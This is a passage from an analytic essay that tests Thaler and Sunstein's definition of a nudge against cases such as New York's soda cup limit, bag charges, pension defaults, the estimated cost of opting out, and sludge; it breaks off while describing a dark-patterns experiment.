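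In real shops the effect may be small. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They looked at pairs of popular wines, one better rated and the other cheaper. When one of the pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on sale, preference shifted towards it by roughly 1 percent. The researchers inferred what was on the shelves from other customers' purchases in the same store that day, so the estimate is approximate.

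Hansen's laptops are a fair example, since shops do sell laptops by price and storage. But the evidence gives little reason to expect that dropping an unpopular dish from a canteen menu will change how diners choose among the rest. Under clause 2, a removal with no predictable effect isn't a nudge anyway.

### Whether a removal can be a nudge

Hansen revises clause 3 so that it protects only "rationally relevant" options. Mongin and Cozic read the original words literally and exclude every reduction of the choice set. They object that Hansen's version could make nudges hard to distinguish from traditional regulation, because it lets a nudge accompany a smaller choice set or a significant change in incentives.

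The 2008 wording favours Mongin and Cozic, since it protects "any options". Another reason to side with them is that somebody would otherwise have to decide which options are irrelevant. Frederick and colleagues offered some people three hotel rooms, including one with nice decor for $180 a night and one with very nice decor at the same price. The nicer room was supposed to make the other pointless, yet 13 percent of these people chose the less nice one, perhaps because they preferred its photograph. An official who withdrew that room as irrelevant would have removed the option they chose.

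The strict reading has the awkward consequence that adding an option can count as a nudge when removing it again does not. A shop that adds laptop C may be nudging its customers towards A. If a regulator then makes the shop withdraw C, customers have the same two laptops they started with, but the regulator has not nudged them, because C had become part of the baseline. This would be a serious problem if only nudges were permissible, but a regulator can defend an intervention on other grounds.

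A different argument for allowing removals concerns people with too many options. Wertheimer, in *Should ‘nudge’ be salvaged?*, objects that taking away some unimportant options may help an overwhelmed person to deliberate, and perhaps make her freer. Saghai (2013), in *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, agrees, but denies that this conflicts with his view. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg between fecund options, which lead to further options, and limited ones, which don't. Closing off a university also closes off the careers it would have led to, whereas removing a few brands of toothpaste closes off very little and may make shopping easier.

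The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't fix the condition as Saghai states it. A shop that drops ten toothpastes shrinks the choice set, and the condition requires the set to be left unaltered or expanded. To say that the shop has preserved its customers' freedom of choice, Saghai must limit the condition to options that matter, and then he faces Hansen's problem of deciding which those are. For example, one of the ten may be the only toothpaste that a customer with an allergy can use.

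Overwhelmed choosers can often be helped without removing any options. A pension website with fifty funds can show five of them first and put the other forty-five behind a link. This keeps most of the benefit of a short menu, and a saver who wants an unusual fund can still find it. Because the shortlist satisfies Saghai's condition as it stands, the toothpaste case is a weak reason to count removals as nudges.

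### New York's soda cups

The best-known dispute about clause 3 began in May 2012, when Mayor Michael Bloomberg proposed to limit sugary drinks in New York's restaurants, cinemas and sports arenas to 16 ounces, a little under half a litre. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Bursting the Bubble on the NYC Soda Ban*, the limit did not apply to grocery and convenience stores, or to diet drinks, juice and alcohol. Hansen reports that Bloomberg called the measure a nudge and that Thaler quickly replied on Twitter: "a BAN is not a NUDGE. The opposite in fact."

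The city's Board of Health approved the limit that September, but Justice Tingling rejected it as "arbitrary and capricious", as the Association for Psychological Science's *A Salvo in the Soda Wars* reports. An appeals court also rejected it in June 2014. *Appeals court overrules NYC food fascists big sodas are back* (2014), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, welcomed that decision. Neither ruling settles whether the limit was a nudge.

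Bloomberg argued that the rule would not stop anyone from drinking more soda, only from buying it all in one serving. Legal Planet's *Mayor Bloomberg and the Granny State* accepts this and calls the limit "an almost-classic form" of nudge. The rule forbade the 32-ounce cup, but a cinema-goer could still drink 32 ounces of cola during the film by buying two smaller cups. Whether it forbade an option therefore depends on whether the option is the cup or the amount of cola.

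Mongin and Cozic's physical definition supports Thaler's view, because a large cup is a physical thing that the seller could no longer provide. Sunstein agrees that the limit was not a nudge. He accepts that people could still buy several containers, but thinks this makes the policy "relatively soft" rather than libertarian. People want drinks "in the sizes that they prefer", he writes, so the size can be part of what they are choosing. This is clearest when people share. Outside the Beltway's *Bloomberg Big Soda Ban Dumber Than We Thought* notes that the rule would have covered the two-litre bottle that comes with a pizza and the pitcher at a child's birthday party. Several cups can hold as much as a pitcher, but they are not much use to a parent who wants to pour each child a little.

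RAND's *Soda 'Ban' May Actually Increase Freedom of Choice* (2012), a commentary by two of its staff, defends the limit by questioning the baseline. It argues that soda companies were shaping people's choices long before the city was. People tend to pick the middle size, and the companies had turned "large" into a middle size by introducing "supersizes". Americans born after the Second World War grew up with bottles of 6 to 8 ounces, so a 16-ounce cup is generous by comparison.

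But Saghai's baseline is the situation just before the city acted, when cinemas were selling bigger cups. If the baseline were several decades old, a government could remove anything invented since without counting as forbidding an option. RAND's argument works better as a version of Hansen's. A customer who buys 16 ounces because it is the middle size might buy less once it is the largest. Removing the bigger cup, an irrelevant option for her, would then have changed her choice. But the bigger cup was a relevant option for people who used to buy it, so even on Hansen's revised definition, the limit could have worked as a nudge on some customers only by forbidding others the cup they wanted.

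The commentary also mentions that shops often charge only about 10 cents more for 32 ounces than for 16, which weakens the two-cup defence. Under the limit, a customer could still have bought 32 ounces of soda, but she would have had to pay the full price of 16 ounces twice unless the seller discounted the second cup.

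## Leaving economic incentives roughly unchanged

The soda limit could also have raised the price of 32 ounces of soda, and clause 4 requires a nudge to work without "significantly changing" people's "economic incentives". Thaler and Sunstein do not say how large a change is significant, or whether effort, pain and embarrassment count as economic.

### Whether only money counts

On the narrowest reading, economic incentives are prices and incomes. Mongin and Cozic note that standard economics suggests this reading. A tax on cake changes its price and a cash grant changes how much the diner can spend, but moving the cake to another shelf changes neither. Schubert's *Exploring the behavioural political economy of nudging* defines nudges this way. It excludes "monetary incentives" and changes to the set of options, but no other incentives. This reading is easy to apply because prices are easy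 to check.

The financial reading also permits things that nobody would call a nudge. Hansen gives the example of a 10,000-volt electric shock. If a canteen wired up its cakes to shock anyone who took one, the cakes would cost the same as before, so on the financial reading the canteen would not have broken clause 4. It would presumably have broken clause 5, since a diner who wants cake can't get it easily, though someone could object that the shock itself is easy to avoid. But a condition on incentives should by itself exclude an electric shock.

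The wired cake resembles a real case. Near the end of their book, Thaler and Sunstein list a dozen nudges, including Disulfiram, a drug that makes alcoholics vomit as soon as they start to drink. Disulfiram doesn't change the price of whisky, but it gives anyone who has taken it a powerful incentive not to drink any. The main difference from the wired cake is that the drinker takes the drug because she wants to stop drinking.

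Hausman and Welch fix the clause by extending it beyond money. On their definition, a nudge must not make the alternatives "appreciably more costly in terms of time, trouble, social sanctions, and so forth". Pain isn't on the list, but it surely belongs under "and so forth". Hansen adopts the broader clause because Econs care about more than money. An Econ would avoid a cake wired to give a shock, so the wiring isn't a nudge under the principle Hansen takes from Thaler and Sunstein, that an Econ would ignore a nudge.

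The repaired wording covers costs added to the alternatives, but it is less clear whether it covers rewards. Saghai describes a company that pays employees a $5,000 bonus if they go to the gym regularly. In the everyday sense, the bonus doesn't make staying at home more expensive, but an economist would say that it does, because anyone who stays at home gives up $5,000. Hansen's version refers to changing people's incentives, which covers both rewards and penalties.

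Thaler and Sunstein had already conceded in their footnote about candy that low "cognitive (rather than material) costs" also "alter incentives". The footnote would be unnecessary if "economic incentives" meant only money, because extra effort could not then break clause 4. It therefore supports a broader reading, although they don't mention pain or shame in it.

Sunstein (2013), in *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism*, suggests that it might be best to place policies on a continuum according to the size of the costs they impose, "of whatever kind". A frightening picture on a cigarette packet could then be a heavier intervention than a small tax, if it upsets smokers enough. For anyone who wants a sharp line, however, he recommends looking only at material costs, and he classes nudges as policies that impose none. Sunstein (2024) still uses something close to this test when he writes that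 fines, taxes and subsidies are not nudges because they impose "significant material incentives". He therefore favours a reading close to the financial one for labelling policies, while accepting that material costs are not all that matters.

### Measuring a cost that has no price

A broad reading of "incentives" handles shocks and beatings better, but it requires measuring non-monetary costs. Mongin and Cozic think this creates a dilemma, because the condition is objective but "virtually powerless" if only money counts, and if mental effort counts too, there is no good way to observe it outside a laboratory.

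They warn that the obvious method, inferring the burden from what people do, risks circularity. Suppose a canteen moves its sweets to a far corner and sales fall by a third. If the fall proves that the walk was a serious burden, the move was not a nudge. But the same reasoning would disqualify every nudge that worked well. It would also count a tiresome route to the sweets as a nudge if diners liked sweets enough to complete it. The canteen could ask diners instead, but people are not very reliable judges of how much effort a choice took.

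Mongin and Cozic propose a compromise based on decision theory, in which a choice depends on the options, the person's financial constraints, her beliefs and her preferences. They count a change in any of these four as a change in economic incentives. They argue that beliefs and preferences are easier to find out than mental effort, because people routinely work out what others believe and want. Under this definition, the shock changes economic incentives because it changes what a diner who knows about it believes about the cake.

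Unfortunately, this definition also excludes convincing warnings. A leaflet that convinces a smoker that cigarettes will probably kill her greatly changes her beliefs. By this definition, it has significantly changed her economic incentives, so it isn't a nudge. But Sunstein counts warnings as nudges, and it would be odd to exclude only the convincing ones.

Measurement may be somewhat less difficult than the dilemma suggests. Behavioral Scientist describes an evaluation of home energy reports, which tell households how their consumption compares with that of similar neighbours. The reports saved the average household $5.52 on natural gas in a heating season, but households were willing to pay only $2.85 for a year's worth of them. The researchers attributed the $2.67 difference to time, comfort and psychological costs. Because they also had evidence of what households would pay, they did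 not have to infer a large cost from a large response.

However, clause 4 may not cover this burden. Hausman and Welch's condition concerns the burden of not following the report, which for many households may be no more than a moment's guilt. A family that turns down the heating feels colder, but that discomfort comes from following the report.

### How large a charge is "significant"

In *Why Nudge?*, Sunstein counts a 5-cent charge for a plastic bag as a nudge. A 5-dollar charge presumably would not count, and Hansen asks what the objective difference is. The charges differ only in size, and whether a sum is large depends on who is paying it. The table gives each charge as a share of weekly spending money for three shoppers who each use five bags a week.

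| Weekly spending money | 5-cent charge (25 cents a week) | 5-dollar charge ($25 a week) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.5% | 50% |
| $500 | 0.05% | 5% |
| $5,000 | 0.005% | 0.5% |

The 5-dollar charge is the same share of the richest shopper's budget as the 5-cent charge is of the poorest shopper's. So if 5 cents is small enough to be a nudge for the poorest shopper, 5 dollars is small enough to be a nudge for the richest. But 5 dollars is half of the poorest shopper's budget, so the same charge can be a nudge for one shopper and not for another.

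The charge could also be compared with the grocery bill or the bag's old price instead of income. Five cents is 0.1% of a $50 grocery bill, but if the bag used to be free, any charge is infinitely large relative to the old price. A policymaker who needs a single verdict could consider the average shopper, but that would overlook the poorest shoppers, who are most likely to find the charge significant.

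Barton and Grüne-Yanoff take the word "significantly" to imply a continuum, with nudges at one end and full taxes and financial rewards at the other. They place the "dollar a day" scheme, another of Thaler and Sunstein's dozen nudges, somewhere in between. Several American cities, including Greensboro, North Carolina, have tried paying teenage mothers a dollar a day for as long as they avoid another pregnancy. Clause 4 concerns the girl's incentives, and $365 a year may be quite a lot to a teenager without a wage, even if the scheme is "a trivial cost to the city", as Thaler and Sunstein say.

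The same list includes a health insurance plan that rewards members with "Vitality Bucks" for going to the gym or having a normal blood-pressure check. Members can exchange them for airline tickets, hotel rooms and electronics. Thaler and Sunstein say the programme is explicitly designed to give people an incentive, so they do not seem to have applied clause 4 very strictly to their own examples.

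Sunstein is stricter about penalties. In *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* he criticises a rival definition because it might count small civil fines as nudges, and he does not regard such fines as libertarian. He imagines a law against smoking with a one-cent fine. The fine is too small to violate clause 4, but clause 3 excludes the law because it forbids smoking. A one-cent tax on cigarettes would forbid nothing and satisfy both clauses, although Sunstein's material-cost test, taken literally, excludes it too.

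### Lotteries, deposits and public test results

Some interventions involve money without being ordinary taxes or payments. The simplest is the charm price, such as 99 cents instead of $1. This 1 percent cut is insignificant whether one counts only money or every kind of burden, but it may raise sales by more than a 1 percent cut normally would, because shoppers focus particularly on the left-hand digit.

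In Hansen's next example, a researcher has $500 to persuade 500 people to complete a survey. She can pay each of them a dollar, or give each a ticket in a draw for an iPad. If the iPad is worth $500, each ticket is worth $1 on average. Switching from dollars to tickets leaves the average payment unchanged, so it meets the condition under both the financial and the broad reading. Hansen expects the tickets to attract more people, since people overestimate small chances and tend to see a ticket as a gift.

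He says that the switch should make no difference to a rational agent. This is true only if the agent is indifferent to risk, because an Econ who dislikes risk would rather have the dollar. The baseline also matters, because the ticket is a small new incentive compared with paying nothing.

Hansen uses such cases to argue that the definition doesn't need the word "significantly". In his version, a nudge works "independently of" changing incentives, and it accounts for the part of the response that the incentive does not explain. With the 5-cent bag charge, for example, some shoppers will bring a bag just to save 5 cents, as an Econ might. Sunstein reports that the charge has a significant effect partly because of loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. A 5-cent discount for bringing a bag would give an Econ practically the same incentive. If the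 charge works better than the discount, the difference is due to a nudge.

This is more precise than asking whether 5 cents is a lot. But a 5-dollar charge might also work partly through loss aversion, and it would then contain a nudge too. So under Hansen's definition, a policy can involve a nudge and still affect people's budgets.

Deposit contracts are harder to classify because they involve two choices. In Saghai's version, doctors invite patients to hand over an agreed sum, which the patients get back in instalments if they meet goals such as losing weight or giving up smoking. A patient who declines loses nothing, so the invitation meets the condition on either reading. Once she has deposited $600, however, every missed goal costs her money, and the contract fails the condition on both readings unless the sum is small for her. Saghai classifies the contract as a disincentive that patients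 choose to impose on themselves because it is hard to resist. The same distinction applies to disulfiram, since offering somebody the drug changes her incentives very little but taking it changes them a great deal.

Another of Saghai's cases comes from Malawi, where people who picked up their HIV test results received a tenth of their daily wage in cash. Because this is a payment, it meets the condition on the financial reading only if the sum is insignificant. For someone who works 300 days a year, it is about 0.03 percent of annual earnings. Saghai doubts that so little money can fully explain the effect, and suggests that people overvalued an immediate benefit.

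But collecting a test result is a small task as well. For someone who works ten hours a day, the payment covers one hour's lost wages, and a perfectly rational person who lived half an hour from the clinic might have gone for that reason alone. So it is hard to be confident that the payment was a nudge and not an ordinary incentive. Saghai leaves the question open, and thinks the answer depends on how far people were misled about what the money was worth to them. On the broad reading, the journey also matters because the payment may only cancel a cost that was already there.

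The two readings differ most clearly on the case of an Indian village where health workers posted children's medical test results in a public place so that fathers would compete to improve their children's health. No price or income changed, so the posting counts as a nudge on the financial reading. Hausman and Welch's broader reading includes social sanctions, so the posting is not a nudge if a father whose child did badly lost face appreciably. Saghai also denies that it is a nudge, arguing that it uses social norms and male rivalry to exert substantial control. The broader reading seems right here, since a father might well prefer a small fine to losing face.

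### Nudges expressed as price changes

An influence that changes no price can affect behaviour as much as a large price change. List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Behavioral Policies*, compared nudges with price changes in five markets, using 1,289 estimates from 610 studies. Their nudges included information, defaults, prompts to set goals, and offers that let people commit themselves in advance, but not financial incentives, legal mandates, medication or therapy.

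For each market, they divided the average percentage by which nudges changed behaviour by the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in demand when the price changes by 1 percent. For example, nudges cut household electricity use by 4.75 percent on average, while a 1 percent price rise cuts it by 0.45 percent. Dividing 4.75 by 0.45 shows that it would take a tax of about 10.6 percent to save as much electricity as the average nudge. The last column of the table gives the published results, which differ slightly from these simple ratios.

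| Market | Average effect of nudges | Price elasticity | Equivalent price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4.75% less | 0.45 | 10.7% rise |
| Water | 6.53% less | 0.38 | 17.3% rise |
| Cigarettes | About 14% less | 0.49 | 28.1% rise |
| Alcohol | 19.10% less | 0.57 | 34.2% rise |
| Flu vaccination | 34.79% more | 0.33 | 104.2% subsidy |

In the United States, the cigarette figure corresponds to a tax of about $2.25 a pack. To match the average vaccination nudge, a government would have to make the vaccine free and pay people a little to get it. These equivalent taxes and subsidies are large partly because people in these markets do not respond much to price. A 4.75 percent saving on electricity is modest, but an ordinary tax would not easily achieve more.

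Some of the figures are less reliable than others. The vaccine result relies on only nine estimates of how people respond to price, compared with 560 for alcohol. The method also assumes that a large price change works like a small one scaled up, which is doubtful when the price falls to zero. List and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the studies of electricity, cigarettes and vaccines, although they report that their main results hold after correcting for it. They also define nudges broadly, counting any informational intervention as one. The alcohol studies come mostly from medical and public health research on brief interventions, which are quite different from putting fruit at eye level.

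If a nudge has the effect of a 28 percent tax, whether it has changed people's incentives significantly depends on whether clause 4 limits what the nudger changes or how strongly people respond. The wording supports the first reading, because it says that incentives must not change significantly. Two pages later, Thaler and Sunstein use the same word about behaviour when they describe a nudge as any factor that "significantly alters the behavior of Humans", so they probably did not mean to exclude large responses. A limit on the response would also disqualify automatic pension enrolment, one of their most successful examples.

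Thaler and Sunstein also recommend making existing prices easier to notice. For example, a thermostat could display the hourly cost of cooling the house by a few more degrees. They suspect that this would change behaviour more than a rise in the price of electricity that people discovered only when the bill came. The thermostat would not change the price, so it satisfies clause 4 however much electricity people save.

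If "economic" is read broadly, a nudge may change economic incentives without changing any price, by making a choice less pleasant. List and colleagues allow for this in their model. A nudge may correct a mistake, for instance by telling a smoker about a risk she had underestimated. It may also impose a psychological burden, as a disturbing picture does if it spoils her enjoyment of each cigarette. Either could produce the same fall in sales and therefore the same equivalent price change, so that price change can't show whether the nudge has altered her incentives.

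In their main analysis, they assume psychic costs are zero. They cite two experiments by Allcott, Cohen, Morrison and Taubinsky (2025), who found practically no psychic cost on average, but also found that nudges correct only part of the underlying mistake. Even if the average is zero, some people could still bear a real psychic cost. For example, a smoker might find the pictures unbearable and go on smoking.

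The difference between a nudge and the equivalent tax is clearest for people who don't change their behaviour. If a household with a $100 electricity bill keeps using as much electricity as before, it pays $110.70 under a 10.7 percent tax, but still pays $100 after reading a letter about its neighbours' electricity use.

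## Easy and cheap to avoid: measuring the cost of opting out

A household can simply throw away a letter about its neighbours' electricity use. Leaving a pension plan or cancelling a subscription takes more effort, and under clause 5 an intervention counts as a nudge only if it takes little effort to avoid.

Near the end of *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein discuss how small the cost of opting out should be, in a reply to readers who want them to be more paternalistic. They admit that they have no "clear definition" of "easily avoided". Their ideal is "one-click" paternalism, the closest that existing technology comes to a costless opt-out, and they hope for "one-thought" or "one-blink" versions later. Some of their own proposals fall short of this ideal. For example, an employee leaving an automatic enrolment plan typically has to fill out and return a form, which they call "not a big cost, but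 more than one click". They think it would be "arbitrary and a bit ridiculous" to fix a limit, so they say only that the costs should be small. In a later online exchange with critics, Thaler said that choosing the disfavoured option should cost nothing wherever possible.

They are right that a limit of, say, ten minutes would be arbitrary. But without a limit, a nudger and a critic can disagree about whether the same form is a nudge, and the book gives them no way to settle it. It would help to know at least what counts as a cost, and to whom.

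Thaler and Sunstein borrow a principle called asymmetric paternalism from a group of behavioural economists and lawyers. It favours policies that help the least sophisticated people a lot and burden the most sophisticated very little. Their example is a sunlamp. Some people fall asleep under it and wake up with third-degree burns. A timer that switches the lamp off would protect them, while a careful user would pay a little money for it and occasionally have to press a button. Thaler and Sunstein describe libertarian paternalism as the version in which the costs to sophisticated people are "kept close to zero".

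They presumably focus on the sophisticated because those people are the most likely to have a good reason to refuse. But the sophisticated are the wrong group for testing whether opting out is easy. A worker who is used to financial paperwork may leave a pension plan in five minutes, while a colleague who reads slowly may need a whole evening and a friend's help. If clause 5 is there to protect the target, the test should measure how hard it is for her to opt out.

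### What the cost consists of

Suppose a firm has enrolled a new employee in its pension plan and she would rather have the money now. To opt out, she may have to pay for a stamp or an hour with an adviser. She has to find the time and fill in paperwork, which may ask for a payroll number she doesn't have to hand. Opting out also takes attention, because she has to remember that the plan exists, find out what it does and decide what she would do instead. Finally, she may be embarrassed to hand the form to a manager who thinks it is foolish to turn down a pension.

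A firm can remove some of the burdens of opting out more easily than others. A website saves an employee the stamp and the trip to the personnel office, and may spare her the manager's disapproval, but she still has to decide whether she needs a pension. Opting out with one click is easy once she knows what she wants, but deciding may have taken her several evenings.

The effort of becoming informed also differs from the other burdens in its effect. A long form keeps people in the default, while a plan that is hard to understand may either keep them there or lead them to opt out without understanding what they are giving up. The opt-out rate alone therefore does not prove that opting out is difficult or that people are making a considered choice.

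### Inferring the cost from behaviour

Economists usually combine all these burdens into one number, k. Let G be what a person would gain by switching from the default to the option she likes best. She switches if G is at least k and otherwise keeps the default.

Suppose a default contribution rate costs one worker $40 compared with the rate she would prefer, a second worker $200 and a third $900. If the cost of opting out, k, is $250, only the third worker leaves. If k falls to $25, all three do. In this model, nobody who stays loses more than k, because anyone with more to lose would have left. This is a good reason to include clause 5 in the definition. If opting out costs little and people respond to costs in this way, a badly chosen default can't hurt anyone much.

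Economists can't observe k directly, so they infer it from how many people stay at the default. In the working paper *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (2011, revised 2015), Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov used records from three American companies that had changed the default contribution rate in their 401(k) plans, the usual type of US employer pension. They compared what newly eligible workers contributed before and after each change.

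They had to jointly estimate how much workers value their contributions and k, the cost of opting out. Employers match contributions only up to a limit, and many workers contribute exactly that much. The size of that cluster shows how strongly workers respond to the match, and therefore roughly what contributing is worth to them. The estimate of k comes from the cluster at the default. The more workers stay there, and the more they give up by staying, the larger k must be.

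About 40 percent of workers behaved as if opting out cost nothing. Among the other 60 percent, the average cost was more than $3,200 and the median more than $2,200, for someone earning $40,000 a year. These results were hard to believe, and Bernheim and colleagues doubt that a typical employee would turn down even $100 to avoid choosing a contribution rate.

The figures are so large because workers seem to give up a lot of money. If an employer adds 50 cents for every dollar a worker contributes, on contributions up to 6 percent of her pay, a worker earning $40,000 can collect $1,200 a year. When the default contribution falls from 3 percent to zero, many people who would otherwise have contributed do not. If k is the only thing keeping them out, it must be larger than everything they are giving up.

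Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, estimates a much smaller cost, about $250. The study uses data from more than 100 American retirement plans and a representative panel of British workers. The main difference is that Choukhmane models a whole working life. A worker who contributes nothing this year can recover some of the lost benefit by contributing more next year, so a modest cost is enough to explain why she does nothing for now.

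An earlier draft, Choukhmane (2019), compares people hired in the year before 34 American plans introduced automatic enrolment with people hired in the year after. Over three years, the median worker who had not been enrolled automatically caught up with the median worker who had. Choukhmane also simulated the careers of 5,000 people to find the values of k, patience and willingness to shift spending over time that best reproduced the real contributions. The best-fitting value of k was $254 for each change of contribution rate.

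The draft also shows how much the estimate of k depends on the model. Choukhmane estimated k at $226 using only the first year's data. The estimate rose to $752 when the simulated workers had to keep their first contribution rate for as long as they stayed in the job. It was $607 when they could withdraw their savings without penalty if they became unemployed.

| Study | What the model assumes | Estimated cost |
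|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and colleagues | Only opting out is costly | Over $3,200 on average, among workers with any cost |
| Bernheim and colleagues | The default also influences what workers want | $54 on average |
| Choukhmane (2019) | Workers can make up for low saving later | $254 |
| Choukhmane (2019), first year only | Workers cannot change their rate within a job | $752 |
| Choukhmane (2025) | Workers can make up for low saving later | About $250 |

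The $54 in the table comes from a second model, in which the default acts as an anchor that pulls people's idea of a sensible contribution towards it. If leaving the default is costly, workers whose ideal rate is close to it won't bother to switch, so there should be a gap in contribution rates on either side of it. Anchoring would instead draw everyone closer to the default without leaving a gap. Bernheim and colleagues found that the anchoring model fitted slightly better, and they consider it the most plausible explanation.

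By contrast, Choukhmane's evidence fits a cost of switching better than it fits anchoring. When an employer raises the default from 3 to 6 percent, an anchor should make workers want to save more. But a worker who would like to save 1 percent may accept a default of 3 percent and opt out of one of 6 percent. The *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* covers 101 plans that raised their defaults. For each percentage point of increase, participation fell by about 0.6 points, and the share of workers contributing something, but less than the old default, rose by about 1.2 points. These changes are small, but anchoring would have moved both figures in the opposite direction.

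Even $250 is not obviously cheap. If a firm charged its workers $250 to leave a pension plan, few people would call the plan a nudge. For someone earning $40,000 a year, $250 is also about twelve hours' pay, and most forms take far less time than that to fill in. Choukhmane intends k to cover much more than the form, including getting advice, paying attention and working out the best choice.

The burden also varies with pay. In the 2019 draft, k is the same for everyone, so it is 1.3 percent of a year's pay for a worker on $20,000 and 0.25 percent for one on $100,000. Among workers who were contributing, the lowest paid were 40 percentage points more likely than the highest paid to stay at the default rate. A version of the model in which the cost rose in proportion to pay did not fit the data. This is some evidence that opting out can be a greater burden for low-paid workers than for high-paid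 ones, although the draft also attributes part of the gap to the larger tax savings available to high earners.

These estimates also complicate a rule that Thaler and Sunstein suggested in 2003, that a company should choose the default from which the fewest people opt out. Bernheim and colleagues found that the rule works fairly well, and that workers lose little under it even where another default would be better. But it makes sense only if the opt-out process stays the same, because a firm could also reduce opt-outs by making the process harder, for example by losing the forms.

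### Effort, inattention and delay

The large estimates are based on the assumption that a worker who does nothing has compared G with k and decided not to opt out, but she may never have made the comparison. Bernheim and colleagues therefore consider models in which the real cost of opting out is only 1 percent of the apparent cost, or about $25 to $30 for a typical person, and ask what else would have to be true.

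One possibility is that workers are inattentive and think about their pensions only when enough money is at stake. If so, reminding them of the decision should make more of them opt out. The evidence is limited and mixed. Bernheim and colleagues mention a survey that drew unenrolled workers' attention to their 401(k) plans, but those who answered were no more likely to enrol afterwards.

Another possible explanation is present bias, the tendency to give today's costs and pleasures extra weight compared with everything later. A worker who is fully aware of this tendency would behave as observed only if she valued the future at one hundredth of the present, which is absurd. A worker who values the future at three quarters of the present could behave the same way, but only if she was almost certain every day that she was about to switch. Bernheim and colleagues doubt this as well, because people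 ought to learn something from a year of failing to switch when they expected to.

But people do seem to break this kind of resolution. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* describes a 2001 survey of employees at a large American company. Sixty-eight percent felt they were saving too little and 24 percent planned to save more in the near future, but only 3 percent followed through.

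Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior*, tested the explanations by randomly assigning employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as matching 50% of their savings did. After further experiments, they concluded that the main causes were present bias and the mental effort of considering alternatives. Similarly, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022) model workers who can change their contributions with almost no effort. In the model, consistent planners ignore the default, but present-biased workers follow it for as long as they stay in the job and may spend the extra savings once they leave.

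Delay can make a minor cost look enormous. Suppose that switching out of a default costs a woman 20 units of trouble today and gives her a benefit worth 1 unit on each later day. She gives everything after today a weight of 0.7. If she expects to stay in the job for another year, switching now is worth 0.7 × 365 − 20 = 235.5 units to her, so she doesn't want to keep the default for good.

But she thinks she can switch tomorrow instead. Seen from today, tomorrow's effort weighs only 0.7 × 20 = 14, so waiting saves her 6 and loses her one day's gain, which weighs 0.7. Since 6 is more than 0.7, she waits. The next day she makes the same calculation and waits again. After a year she has given up gains of 365 to avoid effort of 20, without ever deciding to keep the default.

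An economist who assumed that she had weighed the costs and benefits would conclude that leaving costs her more than 365, about eighteen times the real figure. The same assumption can produce an inferred k of thousands of dollars when leaving requires only a short form.

She would switch today if switching cost 2 instead of 20, because waiting would save her only 0.6 and lose her 0.7. One-click exits may therefore matter more than the minutes they save would suggest. She would also switch today if the office accepted forms only every ninth day, because waiting would then lose her 6.3 and save her 6. Opening the exit less often would thus get her out sooner. If she could foresee her own delays, she would never let more than eight days go by.

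This default was clearly cheap to avoid in one sense, since three weeks of gains would have more than repaid the effort of opting out. But a low k did not guarantee a small loss, as it had seemed to, because she lost 365 with a k of only 20.

A nudger who chooses a default because people put things off can't reasonably ignore that delay when judging how easy it is to opt out. Thaler and Sunstein advise choice architects never to underestimate inertia, and add that its "power can be harnessed". A defender of the default might say that procrastination is the chooser's own failing and has nothing to do with the nudger, but that defense is weaker when the nudger was relying on people to procrastinate.

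Perhaps the default was cheap for her to avoid but not easy, and clause 5 requires both. On that reading, automatic enrolment is not a nudge for a procrastinator who wants to leave, though it is for a colleague who fills in the form on her first day. Thaler and Sunstein could reply that "easy" describes the procedure and not the person, but they would then have to accept that some people stay for years in arrangements that count as easy to avoid.

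### Sludge

Nobody had deliberately made opting out difficult for the woman in the example, but many firms do. In *Nudge, not sludge*, a short 2018 article in *Science*, Thaler described trying to read a review of one of his own books on a London newspaper's website. A month's trial subscription cost £1 and then renewed automatically at the full price. To cancel, he would have had to give 15 days' notice by phoning London during office hours, and the call was not free.

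In the 2021 edition of *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein call sludge "nasty stuff that makes it more difficult to make wise choices". Sunstein's book *Sludge*, from the same year, defines it slightly differently, as friction that stands between people and what they want to get. Both definitions cover Thaler's newspaper and a twenty-page application for financial aid, but only the second covers friction that keeps people from getting something unwise that they want.

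Cooling-off rules are a good example. Since 1972, American buyers have had three days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesman, and some states make couples wait before they can divorce. Thaler and Sunstein like such rules for decisions that people make rarely and in the heat of the moment. The wait for a divorce is friction between a couple and what they want, so it fits Sunstein's description, but it does not fit the other description if it stops them from doing something they would regret.

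The right to cancel also makes it easier to get out of a purchase, while the waiting period makes it harder to get out of a marriage. In California, a divorce takes at least six months to become final, so getting out is not "easy and cheap". Thaler and Sunstein defend cooling-off periods as a few cautious steps beyond libertarian paternalism, and they leave open exactly where a nudge becomes a shove.

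Whether a default surrounded by sludge is a bad nudge or not a nudge at all depends on how much sludge there is and where it lies. The newspaper renewed subscriptions automatically, which could be a nudge on its own, but it also made people phone London to cancel, so the whole arrangement fails clause 5. If subscribers could cancel with a button instead, the arrangement would be a nudge, like any magazine renewal that is easy to cancel, though a bad one if most subscribers would be better off without the paper.

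Sludge can also make it hard to opt in. If a government offers poor families a tax credit but requires a long form to claim it, families receive nothing by default and must complete the form to change that. A long enough form fails clause 5, as the phone call to London does. It fails even if nobody designed it to put people off, because clause 5 concerns only the burden on the applicant.

Some friction is useful. Sunstein accepts that a form may be needed to check eligibility or prevent fraud, and Thaler and Sunstein urge organisations to destroy "unnecessary sludge", which implies that some sludge is worth keeping. A prompt to confirm a deletion takes one click and can stop you losing a file by mistake. But friction can be justified without being small enough to satisfy clause 5, so a justified fraud check may still be too burdensome to form part of a nudge.

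### What a few extra screens can do

The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested how much friction it takes to change people's decisions in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). Dark patterns are website designs that steer or trick users into choices they might not otherwise make. Luguri and Strahilevitz surveyed a large sample of Americans about privacy, then told them they had been signed up for a data protection plan that would be free at first and later charge a monthly fee. The researchers had made up the plan to compare how many people would accept it under three designs.

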